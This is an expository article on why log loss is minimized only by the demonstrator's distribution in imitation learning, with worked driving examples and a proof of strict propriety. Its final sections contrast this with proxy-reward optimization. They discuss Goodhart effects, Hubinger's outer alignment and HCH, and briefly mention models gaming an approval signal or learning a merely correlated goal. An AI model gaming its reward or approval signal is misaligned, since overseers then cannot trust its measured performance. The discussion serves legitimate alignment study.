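# Log loss in imitation learning: an optimum equal to the demonstrator, and the errors short of it

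## Imitation as prediction of a demonstrator

In imitation learning, a model learns to act from recordings of someone acting. The recordings pair what the person saw with what the person did, and include no score for how well the person did. Not needing a score is much of the appeal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while designing a reward that would produce the grasp can be hard.

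The *demonstrator* is the source of the recordings, and may be one person, a crowd or another machine. The *imitator* is the model that learns from the recordings. The *context* is the information available to the imitator when it picks an action, such as a camera image or the text so far. The demonstrator need not be good at the task. Foster and colleagues allow it to be an arbitrary policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, so the same mathematics applies to a careful driver and a reckless one.

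*Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded action as the correct answer to a prediction problem and fits a model to those answers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes it as supervised learning of a direct map from contexts to actions, without an intermediate model of the reward. An engineer collects context-action pairs, chooses a type of model and a loss function, and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the loss over the recordings. Several loss functions would work, but the log loss is the usual choice for models that output probabilities, both in language modeling and in the robotics work surveyed in *Physical AI* (2026).

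Driving is one of the oldest applications of imitation learning. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, which *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) credits with pioneering the approach, learned to choose one of a set of steering angles from a camera image and laser range measurements. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo worked at a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), training models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They cut each trajectory into discrete "motion tokens", small displacements on the map, and trained the model to predict the next one.

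Writing has the same structure, where the text so far is the context and the next word is the action. Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the correspondence by treating next-token prediction as the special case of behavior cloning in which taking an action just appends it to the context.

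### Why the demonstrator is a distribution

A demonstrator may take different actions in the same context, so a function that gives one action per context cannot always describe it. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) observe in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that the camera image at a road junction does not determine whether the car should turn left, turn right or go straight, so the mapping from image to control "is no longer a function". Pomerleau had already found that at forks the network could output two very different directions, and the steering oscillated between them. A model that outputs a single angle and is trained on squared error also fails. If half the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left at a fork and half steer 20 degrees right, the model's best output is the average, zero degrees, which sends the car toward the divider.

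*Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020) measured how people complete sentences. At least 100 people per sentence typed the first word that came to mind. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee" and 8% "nest", and the rest gave less common answers, such as "disease". After "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour".

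An imitator that always answered "hive" would agree with a randomly chosen participant 43% of the time, while one that gave each answer as often as the participants did would agree only about 24% of the time. The second is the better copy of the participants, so counting matches is a poor way to measure imitation.

The spread in Peelle and colleagues' data comes from pooling people: each participant typed one word, so the 0.43 describes the group. At the junction, the spread comes from the driver's destination, which the camera cannot see. Codevilla and colleagues object to treating this spread as mere randomness, because a car that copied it faithfully would make arbitrary turns and be useless to its passenger. They enlarged the context by giving the network a command such as "turn right at the next intersection" along with the image. The demonstrator's distribution always depends on the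 context, and a richer context can turn a 60–30–10 split into near certainty.

### Log loss and the cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose a camera image shows a junction where drivers go straight with probability 0.6, turn right with probability 0.3 and turn left with probability 0.1, so p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The imitator forecasts a distribution q over these three actions, and then a driver takes one of them.

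The *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the action that occurred. If the forecast assigned probability 0.5 to a right turn and the driver turned right, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The loss would be 4.605 if that probability were 0.01, and infinite if it were zero. Losses computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

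Suppose now that the imitator is overconfident about the commonest action and forecasts q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| Action | Demonstrator p | Loss when forecasting p | Forecast q | Loss when forecasting q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Left | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Average over the drivers | | 0.898 | | 1.055 |

The 0.898 is the *entropy* of p, the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the demonstrator's distribution perfectly. It measures how unpredictable the drivers are given this image. Peelle and colleagues computed the same quantity for their sentences: 2.66 bits (1.84 nats) for the one about bees and 0.48 bits (0.33 nats) for the one about the baby.

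The 1.055 is the *cross-entropy* of q under p, the average log loss of a forecaster who uses q while the drivers follow p. The difference is 0.157 nats, the *excess loss*. One can also compute it directly:

$$KL(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = -0.173+0.330+0=0.157$$

This sum is the *forward KL* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It equals the excess loss because, for each action, ln(p/q) is the loss of q minus the loss of p. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

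The overconfident forecast q has a lower log loss than the true forecast p on the 60% of trips when the driver goes straight, but a higher loss when the driver turns right. Showing that q is worse than p therefore requires averaging the loss over the demonstrator's own choices, since no single outcome is enough.

Training minimizes the total log loss over the recorded actions. This is the same as maximizing the probability of the recordings, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The objective is also called cross-entropy loss or negative log-likelihood. With its sign flipped, it is the logarithmic score, a term that *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng et al., 2024) takes from statistical decision theory.

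### Other measures of the gap

Forward KL is the measure that training minimizes, but three others come up constantly.

*Reverse KL*, KL(q‖p), swaps the two distributions, so the average is over the imitator's choices. In the example it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.120.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) gives an equivalent formula, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here the drivers go straight 60% of the time and the imitator 80%, so the distance is 0.2.

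The square of the *Hellinger distance* is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the actions. Here the square is 0.068, so the distance is 0.261. *Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models* (2020) puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, which would make the square 0.034 and keeps it between 0 and 1 in general. The figures here omit that factor, as do Foster and colleagues and Rohatgi and colleagues.

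It helps to use more than one measure because they can disagree sharply when the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Let q = (0.9, 0.1, 0), so that the imitator never turns left. The forward KL is infinite, because one driver in ten does turn left. The other measures are moderate, with reverse KL at 0.255, total variation at 0.3 and squared Hellinger at 0.184. Hellinger distance, unlike log loss, has an upper limit, which is part of why statisticians usually state guarantees for maximum likelihood in Hellinger distance.

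### Too little data and too little capacity

An imitator can fail to match p for two reasons. Suppose the recordings hold only ten passes through the junction: seven straight, two right and one left. A model free to output any three probabilities will fit these frequencies exactly, with q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for an excess loss of 0.029 nats. This error comes from chance in a small sample, and more recordings shrink it toward zero.

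Suppose instead that recordings are unlimited but the model is built to always give left and right turns equal probability. The set of distributions that a model can represent is its *model class*. Here p lies outside the model class, which is called *misspecification*. (When p lies inside, the problem is called realizable or well-specified.) The best forecast in this class is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which has an excess loss of 0.052, and more recordings would not lower it.

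Put both defects together and the restricted model, fitted to the ten passes, forecasts (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Its average loss is 0.973, which splits exactly:

$$0.973 = \underbrace{0.898}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{0.052}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{0.023}_{\text{data}}$$

In practice, misspecification is less obvious. Rohatgi and colleagues list a driving policy that sees only the present moment while the demonstrator responds to the whole history, a model of limited size fitted to all the text on the internet, and a small model trained to copy a larger one. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from current robotics. Many robot policies generate an action by passing random noise through a learned map. A smooth map cannot put much probability on many well-separated actions. To cover them all, the map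 must either change very sharply somewhere or produce in-between actions that nobody demonstrated.

The Waymo researchers, who trained 84 driving models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, write the loss as much the same three-way split:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second term goes to zero as the model grows and the third as the data grow, while E, which they interpret as the entropy of the driving data, remains constant. Language-model researchers use the same formula. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) interprets its E as the entropy of natural text, the loss that would remain even with an infinite model and infinite data.

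With real demonstrators, we can measure only the total loss, not E. In the junction example we could calculate E and the rest of the loss separately because p was given. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a constant floor explains well how their losses flattened out, but they did not claim that the floor was the entropy of driving. It could equally come from the limited dataset, from overlapping or repeated training examples, or from the limited set of perception features the model received. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that two formulas fitted to its models imply very different floors, one substantial and one near zero. It argues for the lower floor on the grounds that a long enough prefix is usually unique in the corpus, so only one continuation ever follows it. That seems a weak argument about programmers, since one recorded continuation does not show that the programmer could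 have written nothing else.

The loss on real text is therefore an upper bound on the text's entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) use this bound in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Across four language models, they found that the loss per character on web text was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. So the lowest achievable loss depends on how much context the imitator gets.

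Sentence-completion data offer a rare chance to compare a language model with a measured p. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) makes this comparison using Peelle and colleagues' sentences and the Pythia models, a family of open language models in several sizes. Larger models matched people better, but even the best-fitting model gave a probability of only around 0.25 to words that about three in four people had written. This adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, to the log loss each time such a word is the answer. Jacobs and Grobol interpret the gap as miscalibration. Some of it may also arise because Pythia learned to imitate the people who wrote a huge text collection, and even a perfect imitator of them would not exactly match paid online participants typing the first word that came to mind.

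### From one action to a sequence

Drivers and writers act many times in a row. The number of actions or tokens in one sequence is the *horizon*, H. Each training example in Waymo's data contains 176 motion tokens to predict, covering eight road users over eleven seconds. Scheibner and colleagues examined a language model that was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything before it, so the log loss of the sequence is the sum of the losses at the steps.

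During training, each of those steps starts from a context the demonstrator produced. In use, the context also includes the imitator's own earlier actions. For example, if the imitator lets a car drift toward the edge of the road, it receives camera images that no careful driver recorded.

The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Physical AI* warns that low loss on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee that a robot completes its task, and recommends running the full task as well. Baniodeh and colleagues put their models in control of a simulated car and found that failures fell steadily as training compute grew, much as the loss did. But they counted a scenario as a failure if the car collided or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. Much of their failure measure was therefore itself a measure of imitation, which favors that result.

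The log loss is lowest when the model equals the demonstrator. Most training objectives have no such exact description of their optimum. The policy that maximizes a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, may be one that nobody wanted. Every imitator with finite data and a finite model stops short of the log loss minimum, by an amount that its developers can rarely measure. The remaining question is what we can conclude about these models from knowing the optimum.

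## Why only the demonstrator's distribution minimizes the log loss

The theory behind this optimum began with weather forecasting. A badly designed grading scheme will reward a forecaster who believes that rain is 50% likely but announces 70%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a scheme that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

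Such a scheme is a *scoring rule*, a function S(q, a) that gives a loss for each forecast q and each action a that might then occur. When the actions come from a distribution p, the expected loss of forecasting q is

$$S(q,p)=\sum_a p(a)\,S(q,a)$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if S(p,p) ≤ S(q,p) for every p and q, so that someone who believes p can do no better than report p. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that every other report does worse. Strictness matters for imitation because a rule that gave every forecast a loss of 5, whatever happened, would be proper, but an imitator would learn nothing from it.

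Du (2020) stresses in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that propriety depends only on the scoring rule's formula. So p can be the demonstrator's distribution and q the model's, even though an imitator has no beliefs to misreport.

Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general definition of a proper scoring rule and described every such rule for a finite set of outcomes. In 1971 Savage made these rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) attributes the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) extended McCarthy's description to outcomes of any kind.

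When there are only two outcomes, say straight and not straight, McCarthy's description can be drawn as a graph of an honest forecaster's expected loss against the true probability of going straight. For a proper rule the curve is an arch (a concave function). Reporting q fixes one loss for each outcome, so the expected loss of that report is a straight line in the true probability, and the line touches the arch at q. An arch lies below its tangents, so any report other than the truth has a higher expected loss. With the log score and drivers who go straight 60% of the time, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.673 (on the arch), and a forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.778 (on its tangent). Every arch without a straight stretch gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

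### The proof for the log loss

The proof for the log loss requires only one fact about logarithms, that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1.

Take any forecast q and consider the actions with p(a) > 0. If q(a) = 0 for one of them, the expected loss is infinite and q is certainly not the minimum. Otherwise put x = q(a)/p(a) for each of these actions, multiply by p(a) and add up:

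$$-KL(p\|q)=\sum_{p(a)>0}p(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\;\le\;\sum_{p(a)>0}p(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-1\right)=\sum_{p(a)>0}q(a)-1\;\le\;0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1 over any set of actions. So the excess loss, KL(p‖q), is never negative, which is Gibbs' inequality.

The excess loss is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. The first is an equality only if q(a) = p(a) for every action the demonstrator takes. Those probabilities add up to 1, so q(a) must be 0 for every action the demonstrator never takes. Therefore q = p, and the log score is strictly proper.

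For example, at the junction, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the overconfident forecast is q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The terms p(x − 1) are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, which sum to zero. The terms p ln x sum to −0.157, the negative of the excess loss found earlier.

A second argument gives a better sense of how training moves q toward p. Suppose the overconfident imitator shifts a little probability from straight to right. The right turns lower the average loss at a rate of p/q = 0.3/0.1 = 3 per unit of probability, while the straight trips raise it at a rate of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so moving 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.021. Shifts stop helping only when the ratio p(a)/q(a) is the same for every action. Since both distributions add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so q equals p.

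### Other rules at the same junction

Several other rules have the same optimum as the log loss, but some plausible ones do not. The table gives the expected loss of three forecasts for the same drivers. ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities in q.

| Rule | Loss when action a occurs | True p (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Overconfident (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Certain (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
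| Log | −ln q(a) | 0.898 | 1.055 | infinite |
| Brier | 1 − 2q(a) + ‖q‖² | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| Spherical | −q(a)/‖q‖ | −0.678 | −0.640 | −0.600 |
| Zero-one | 0 if a is the likeliest action in q, otherwise 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Linear | −q(a) | −0.460 | −0.520 | −0.600 |

The Brier and spherical scores have their minimum only at p. The excess Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between p and q, which is zero only when they are equal. For the spherical score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σp(a)q(a) ≤ ‖p‖‖q‖, with equality only when q is a multiple of p, and the only multiple of p that sums to 1 is p.

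The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. Going straight is the most likely action in all three forecasts, so each scores 0.4. A model trained on this score could learn the drivers' most common choice without learning how often they turn.

The linear score is improper. Each unit of probability placed on straight lowers the expected loss by 0.6, against 0.3 for right and 0.1 for left, however much probability is already there. The expected loss is therefore lowest at (1, 0, 0). With the log loss, the benefit of adding probability to an action shrinks as that action's probability grows. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, despite its intuitive appeal, also fails on a continuous quantity. A forecaster who believes that the quantity follows a standard bell curve can expect a better score than that curve would earn by announcing a flat distribution that covers less than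 0.83 standard deviations either side of the center. They note that a similar score, which Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999, is also improper.

The linear score Σp(a)q(a) is the chance that an action drawn from the imitator matches the action of a randomly chosen driver. Rewarding the imitator for each match would train a car that never turns, just as the same reward on sentence completions would train a model that always answers "hive".

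Regression with squared error goes wrong in another way. If the three actions are coded as steering angles, with 0 degrees for straight, +20 for right and −20 for left, the drivers' mean angle is 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 degrees, and their variance is 144. A model that outputs an angle m has an expected squared error of (m − 4)² + 144, so the best output is again the average, 4 degrees. Waghmare and Ziegel classify squared error as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through its mean. The forecast (0.8, 0.2, 0) also has a mean of 4 degrees, so it has the same expected squared error as the true distribution.

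Squared error is the log loss of a model that can output only bell curves of one fixed width. The negative log-density of such a curve is (y − m)²/2σ² plus a constant, where y is the recorded angle, m the predicted mean and σ the fixed width. If the model also predicts the width, minimizing the log loss recovers the variance along with the mean. The result is a single hump centered on 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 12, which still does not show the drivers' three separate choices. Cutting the angles into bins and predicting a probability for each bin removes the restriction to bell curves.

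All strictly proper rules rank the demonstrator's distribution p first, but they can rank other forecasts differently. Suppose p is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with left turns as the third action. The forecast (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) is nearly right except about left turns, while (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) is moderately wrong throughout. The first has the lower excess Brier loss (0.016 against 0.035), but the second has the lower excess log loss (0.046 against 0.152). Du gives a case in which four strictly proper rules produce three different rankings. The outcomes follow a standard bell curve, and one forecast is too wide by the same factor that the other is too narrow. The log and quadratic scores favor the wide forecast, the spherical score ties them, and the continuous ranked probability score, a rule popular in meteorology, favors the narrow one. The choice of rule therefore matters when the learner can't match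 p exactly, and Shao and colleagues have explored training language models with strictly proper rules other than the log loss.

### Looking only at what happened

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, so preferring the log loss requires a further reason. Bernardo (1979) gave one in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, while studying how scientists should choose experiments.

Call a scoring rule *local* if the loss depends only on which action occurred and on the probability that the forecast gave to it. The Brier and spherical scores are not local, since ‖q‖ also depends on the probabilities of actions that did not occur. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state Bernardo's result for discrete outcomes. When there are more than two, a local rule is proper if and only if it has the form

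$$S(q,a)=c(a)-\lambda\ln q(a),\qquad \lambda>0$$

The term c(a) does not depend on the forecast, and λ only changes the unit, for instance from nats to bits, so the log loss is in effect the only such rule.

For smooth rules the reason takes a few lines. Write the loss on action a as a function s_a of the probability that the forecast gave to a. If p is the best forecast, then shifting a little probability between two actions a and b must not help, which requires

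$$p(a)\,s_a'(p(a))=p(b)\,s_b'(p(b))$$

This must hold for every p. If we keep p(a) fixed and vary p(b), letting a third action absorb the difference, the left side does not change. The right side must therefore be a constant, which we can call −λ. A function of t with slope −λ/t is a constant minus λ ln t. With only two actions, the argument fails because no third action can absorb the difference. The rule (1 − q(a))² is then both local and strictly proper.

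Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should be local. Bernardo, quoted by Ehm and Gneiting, held that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth or its immediate neighborhood. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, because atmospheric scientists have often wanted to give credit for near misses. If a driver steers 20 degrees to the right and the forecast gave that bin a probability of 0.1, the log loss is 2.303 whether the other 0.9 was on 19 degrees to the right or 40 degrees to the left.

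Du replies that nonlocal rules can favor the wrong forecast. The continuous ranked probability score does give credit for near misses. Its loss is

$$E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Apply it to a fork where the forecast is 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, with probability one half each. The loss is 10 if the driver turns right. It is also 10 if the driver goes straight at the divider, which the forecast had ruled out. The log loss is 0.693 in the first case and infinite in the second. The Brier score has a milder form of the same problem. If the driver goes straight at the junction, the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) gets a loss of 0.500 and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) gets 0.454, although the second gave less probability to what happened.

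For training, the practical argument for locality seems stronger than either side's argument in that dispute. A recording contains one action per context, never the distribution p, and a local rule needs only the probability the model gave that action. This saves little computation on a single token, because a language model computes the probabilities of all the tokens anyway, but it saves a great deal on a whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^19,247 possible texts of 4,096 tokens, and the Brier score of a text would require the squared probability of every one of them.

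Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry point out that the log loss cannot be computed from a forecast known only up to a constant factor, so the probabilities must be normalized. Language models do this one token at a time. For models that cannot normalize, Waghmare and Ziegel describe another strictly proper rule, the Hyvärinen score, which does not need the constant and underlies much of modern generative modeling.

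Training on samples is also why engineers minimize forward KL rather than another measure of the gap. An expected score is an average over the demonstrator's actions, so engineers can estimate it by averaging over the recorded ones. Reverse KL contains ln p(a), which the recordings don't include. Waghmare and Ziegel report that total variation and Hellinger distance also lack a proper scoring rule, so no loss that engineers can average over the recordings has either distance as its excess over the minimum.

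### Whole sequences

The step losses add up, as before, to minus the log-likelihood of the whole sequence:

$$-\ln q(x_1,\dots,x_H)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}-\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The proof of strict propriety applies to distributions over sequences just as it does to distributions over single actions. The summed loss is therefore lowest only when the imitator's distribution over entire sequences equals the demonstrator's. The excess loss splits in the same way:

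$$KL(p\|q)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}E_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[KL\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here x_{<t} stands for everything before step t. Each context counts in proportion to how often the demonstrator reaches it.

Suppose the overconfident imitator faces a second decision after the junction. It matches the drivers exactly after going straight or turning right. After a left turn, it reaches a crossing where drivers stop 90% of the time and it stops 50% of the time, which gives an excess loss of 0.368 there. Only one driver in ten turns left, so the crossing adds 0.037 to the 0.157 from the junction, for a total of 0.194.

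Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) show in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* that a sum of proper scores for conditional distributions is itself proper, so Brier scores summed token by token would also be proper for a whole text. That sum would differ from the Brier score of the text as a single outcome, whereas the log loss is the same calculated either way.

Driving recordings contain more than the driver's actions, because each action changes what the camera sees next. Let h_t be the history of images and actions up to step t, and let E be the environment's probability for the next image o. The probability of a whole recording under the imitator is then

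$$E(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} q(a_t\mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The demonstrator's probability for a recording has p in place of q and the same environment terms E, so these terms cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The excess loss over whole recordings is therefore the sum of the excess losses on the actions, and an engineer can minimize it without modeling traffic or physics. In language modeling there are no environment terms to cancel, since the next context is just the old one with a token added.

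The cancellation depends on E being the same whoever drives, and this fails when the demonstrator acts on something the imitator cannot see.

### What exactly the optimum is

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem for forecasts that depend on context. A strictly proper rule has its lowest expected loss if and only if the forecast in each context equals the distribution of actions given that context, except on a set of contexts with probability zero. For an imitator, the context is what the imitator sees, which may be less than what the demonstrator saw.

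A parked van hides the sidewalk from a car's camera but not from the driver, who sits higher up. A pedestrian steps out on 5% of approaches, and the driver brakes on exactly those. Given the camera image alone, the probability of braking is 0.05, so the optimal imitator brakes on a random 5% of approaches and drives on in 95% of the cases where there is a pedestrian. Its excess loss is still zero, because it brakes as often as the driver does and the recordings do not show the pedestrian who determines when the driver brakes. The consequences of driving on also change, since the road is always clear when the human driver does it but sometimes isn't when the imitator does.

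When the recordings come from many people, the optimum is a mixture of them, weighted by their shares of the data. Suppose that 80% of drivers are careful and accelerate at a yellow light with probability 0.1, while 20% are reckless and accelerate with probability 0.9. An imitator that sees only the present image should accelerate with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which matches no driver in the data. If the imitator also sees the trip so far, and the driver accelerated at the first yellow light, the chance that the driver is reckless rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and the imitator should accelerate at the second light with probability 0.65. With enough history, the optimal imitator identifies which kind of driver it is copying and continues in the same manner, even if that driver is reckless.

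The imitator with the lowest log loss makes the demonstrator's mistakes as often as the demonstrator does. If drivers forget to signal on 2% of turns, log loss is lowest when the imitator gives "no signal" a probability of 0.02. An imitator that forgot on only 0.1% of turns would be a better driver, but its log loss would be 0.041 nats per turn higher than the minimum.

These results are about the imitator's probabilities, and its behavior matches the demonstrator's only if it samples its actions from them. A car that had learned the demonstrator's distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) exactly but always took the most likely action would behave according to (1, 0, 0), the distribution that optimizes the linear score.

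Contexts of probability zero are an exception because the expected loss weights each context by how often the demonstrator reaches it. For example, perhaps no recorded driver ever let the car slide onto the verge at speed. An imitator that would brake there and one that would accelerate are then both optimal, provided they match the demonstrator everywhere else. Which one training produces depends on how the model generalizes from the contexts that do occur.

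## Why optimizing a proxy reward leaves a gap and the log loss does not

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses among three actions, A, B and C, whose true values to the people it serves are 1.0, 0.8 and −10. Judging true value takes an expert and is too slow for training, so the developers write a proxy reward that gives them 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The demonstrator is an experienced operator who takes A 69.99% of the time, B 30% of the time and C, by mistake, 0.01% of the time.

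| Action | True value | Proxy reward | Demonstrator | Optimum of the proxy | Optimum of the log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6999 | 0 | 0.6999 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3000 | 0 | 0.3000 |
| C | −10 | 1.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Average true value | | | 0.939 | −10 | 0.939 |

An agent gets the best expected proxy reward, like the best linear score, by putting all its probability on one action, here C. The log loss has its only minimum at the operator's distribution, so an imitator that reaches this minimum takes C once in 10,000 times, as the operator does.

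The proxy would pass most checks. Averaged over the operator's actions, it misses the true value by only 0.031. If an expert reviewed 1,000 recorded actions, there is a 90% chance that C would not be among them, and the proxy would then rank everything in the sample correctly. But optimizing the proxy changes how often each action occurs. C's −10 has a weight of 0.0001 under the operator and 1 under the policy that maximizes the proxy. Training on the log loss never changes those weights, because the loss is averaged over the operator's actions whatever the imitator does.

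Developers rarely maximize a proxy outright. A common compromise in language-model training is to start from an imitator and maximize the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from it. If the imitator equals p and the penalty is KL(q‖p)/β, the best policy is

$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where U is the proxy reward and β sets how hard the developers optimize.

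| β | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 0.0010 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| 40 | 0.0077 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| 60 | 0.0544 | 1.005 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.7589 | 1.076 | −7.35 |

The true value rises at first, because the policy is giving up B for A, and peaks near β = 20. It then collapses while the proxy keeps improving, so developers who watch only the proxy cannot tell when to stop. But the table also shows a drawback of imitation, since a policy lightly optimized on the proxy does better than the operator, while a perfect imitator only matches the operator.

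The log loss guarantees only that its optimum matches the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstrator's behavior is good. If C had a true value of −100,000, one mistake in 10,000 would lower the operator's average to −9.06, and a perfect imitator would have the same average.

### A loss that is safe at its optimum

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines terms for this difference between objectives. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize the loss we gave it. A loss function is *outer aligned at optimum* if every possible model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. Such models may still make honest mistakes, but the condition fails if even one of them is not trying to do what we want. The proxy reward above fails because its only optimum takes C every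 time.

Hubinger argues that the optimum matters, even though no training run reaches it, because developers replace architectures often but tend to keep a loss function and train stronger models on it. A loss that produces acceptable behavior in this year's model may stop doing so once a stronger model reaches a lower loss, as happened with the proxy reward between β = 20 and β = 60. That decline is much less likely if the behavior at the optimum is known to be acceptable.

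With imitation, we can say what lies at the bottom. Hubinger applied the idea to *imitative amplification*, a scheme in which a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the person-with-model, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger describes the limit as a huge tree of humans consulting each other, which Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Whether HCH is safe depends on the humans and their instructions. But people can at least reason about a tree of humans. (Christiano, for his part, worries that the humans in such a tree could outgrow what the model can represent.)

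If the model is instead trained to maximize the approval of the person it is helping, the limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models, each trying to win the approval of the humans and models below it. Hubinger thinks it is hard to guarantee anything about that tree, particularly since the models could game the approval signal. The exception is when the person writes down an answer before seeing the model's, and approval measures only the distance between the two. Approval is then an imitation loss, and the limit is HCH again. Hubinger doubts that this would work in practice, because people who see the model's answer may change how they rate it.

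### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as optimization that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes the four types that Scott Garrabrant introduced. Hubinger claims that a loss whose optimum is aligned almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal types, and that the regressional and adversarial types can occur only before training reaches the optimum.

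The tables show the extremal type, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Here, that is the region where C is common. Hubinger dismisses this type on the grounds that we know the model behaves like the demonstrator at the extreme of an imitation loss. This is convincing for contexts that the demonstrator reaches, but it doesn't cover a car sliding onto a verge where no recorded driver has been, because the log loss doesn't constrain the imitator there.

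In the causal type, an action by the person using the proxy breaks its relationship to the goal. Suppose careful drivers brake gently because they keep their distance, and developers reward gentle braking. The resulting car may follow too closely and hit the vehicle ahead because it brakes too gently. An imitator that matches careful drivers in every context must match their following distance as well as their braking, so it cannot learn the gentle braking without the distance that allows it.

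The regressional type comes from noise, because selecting hard for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If the measure is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Imitation has this problem whenever data are finite, as with the ten passes through the junction, and the problem disappears only in the limit of infinite data. Hubinger worries about the form in which a model has learned a goal that merely correlated with low loss during training.

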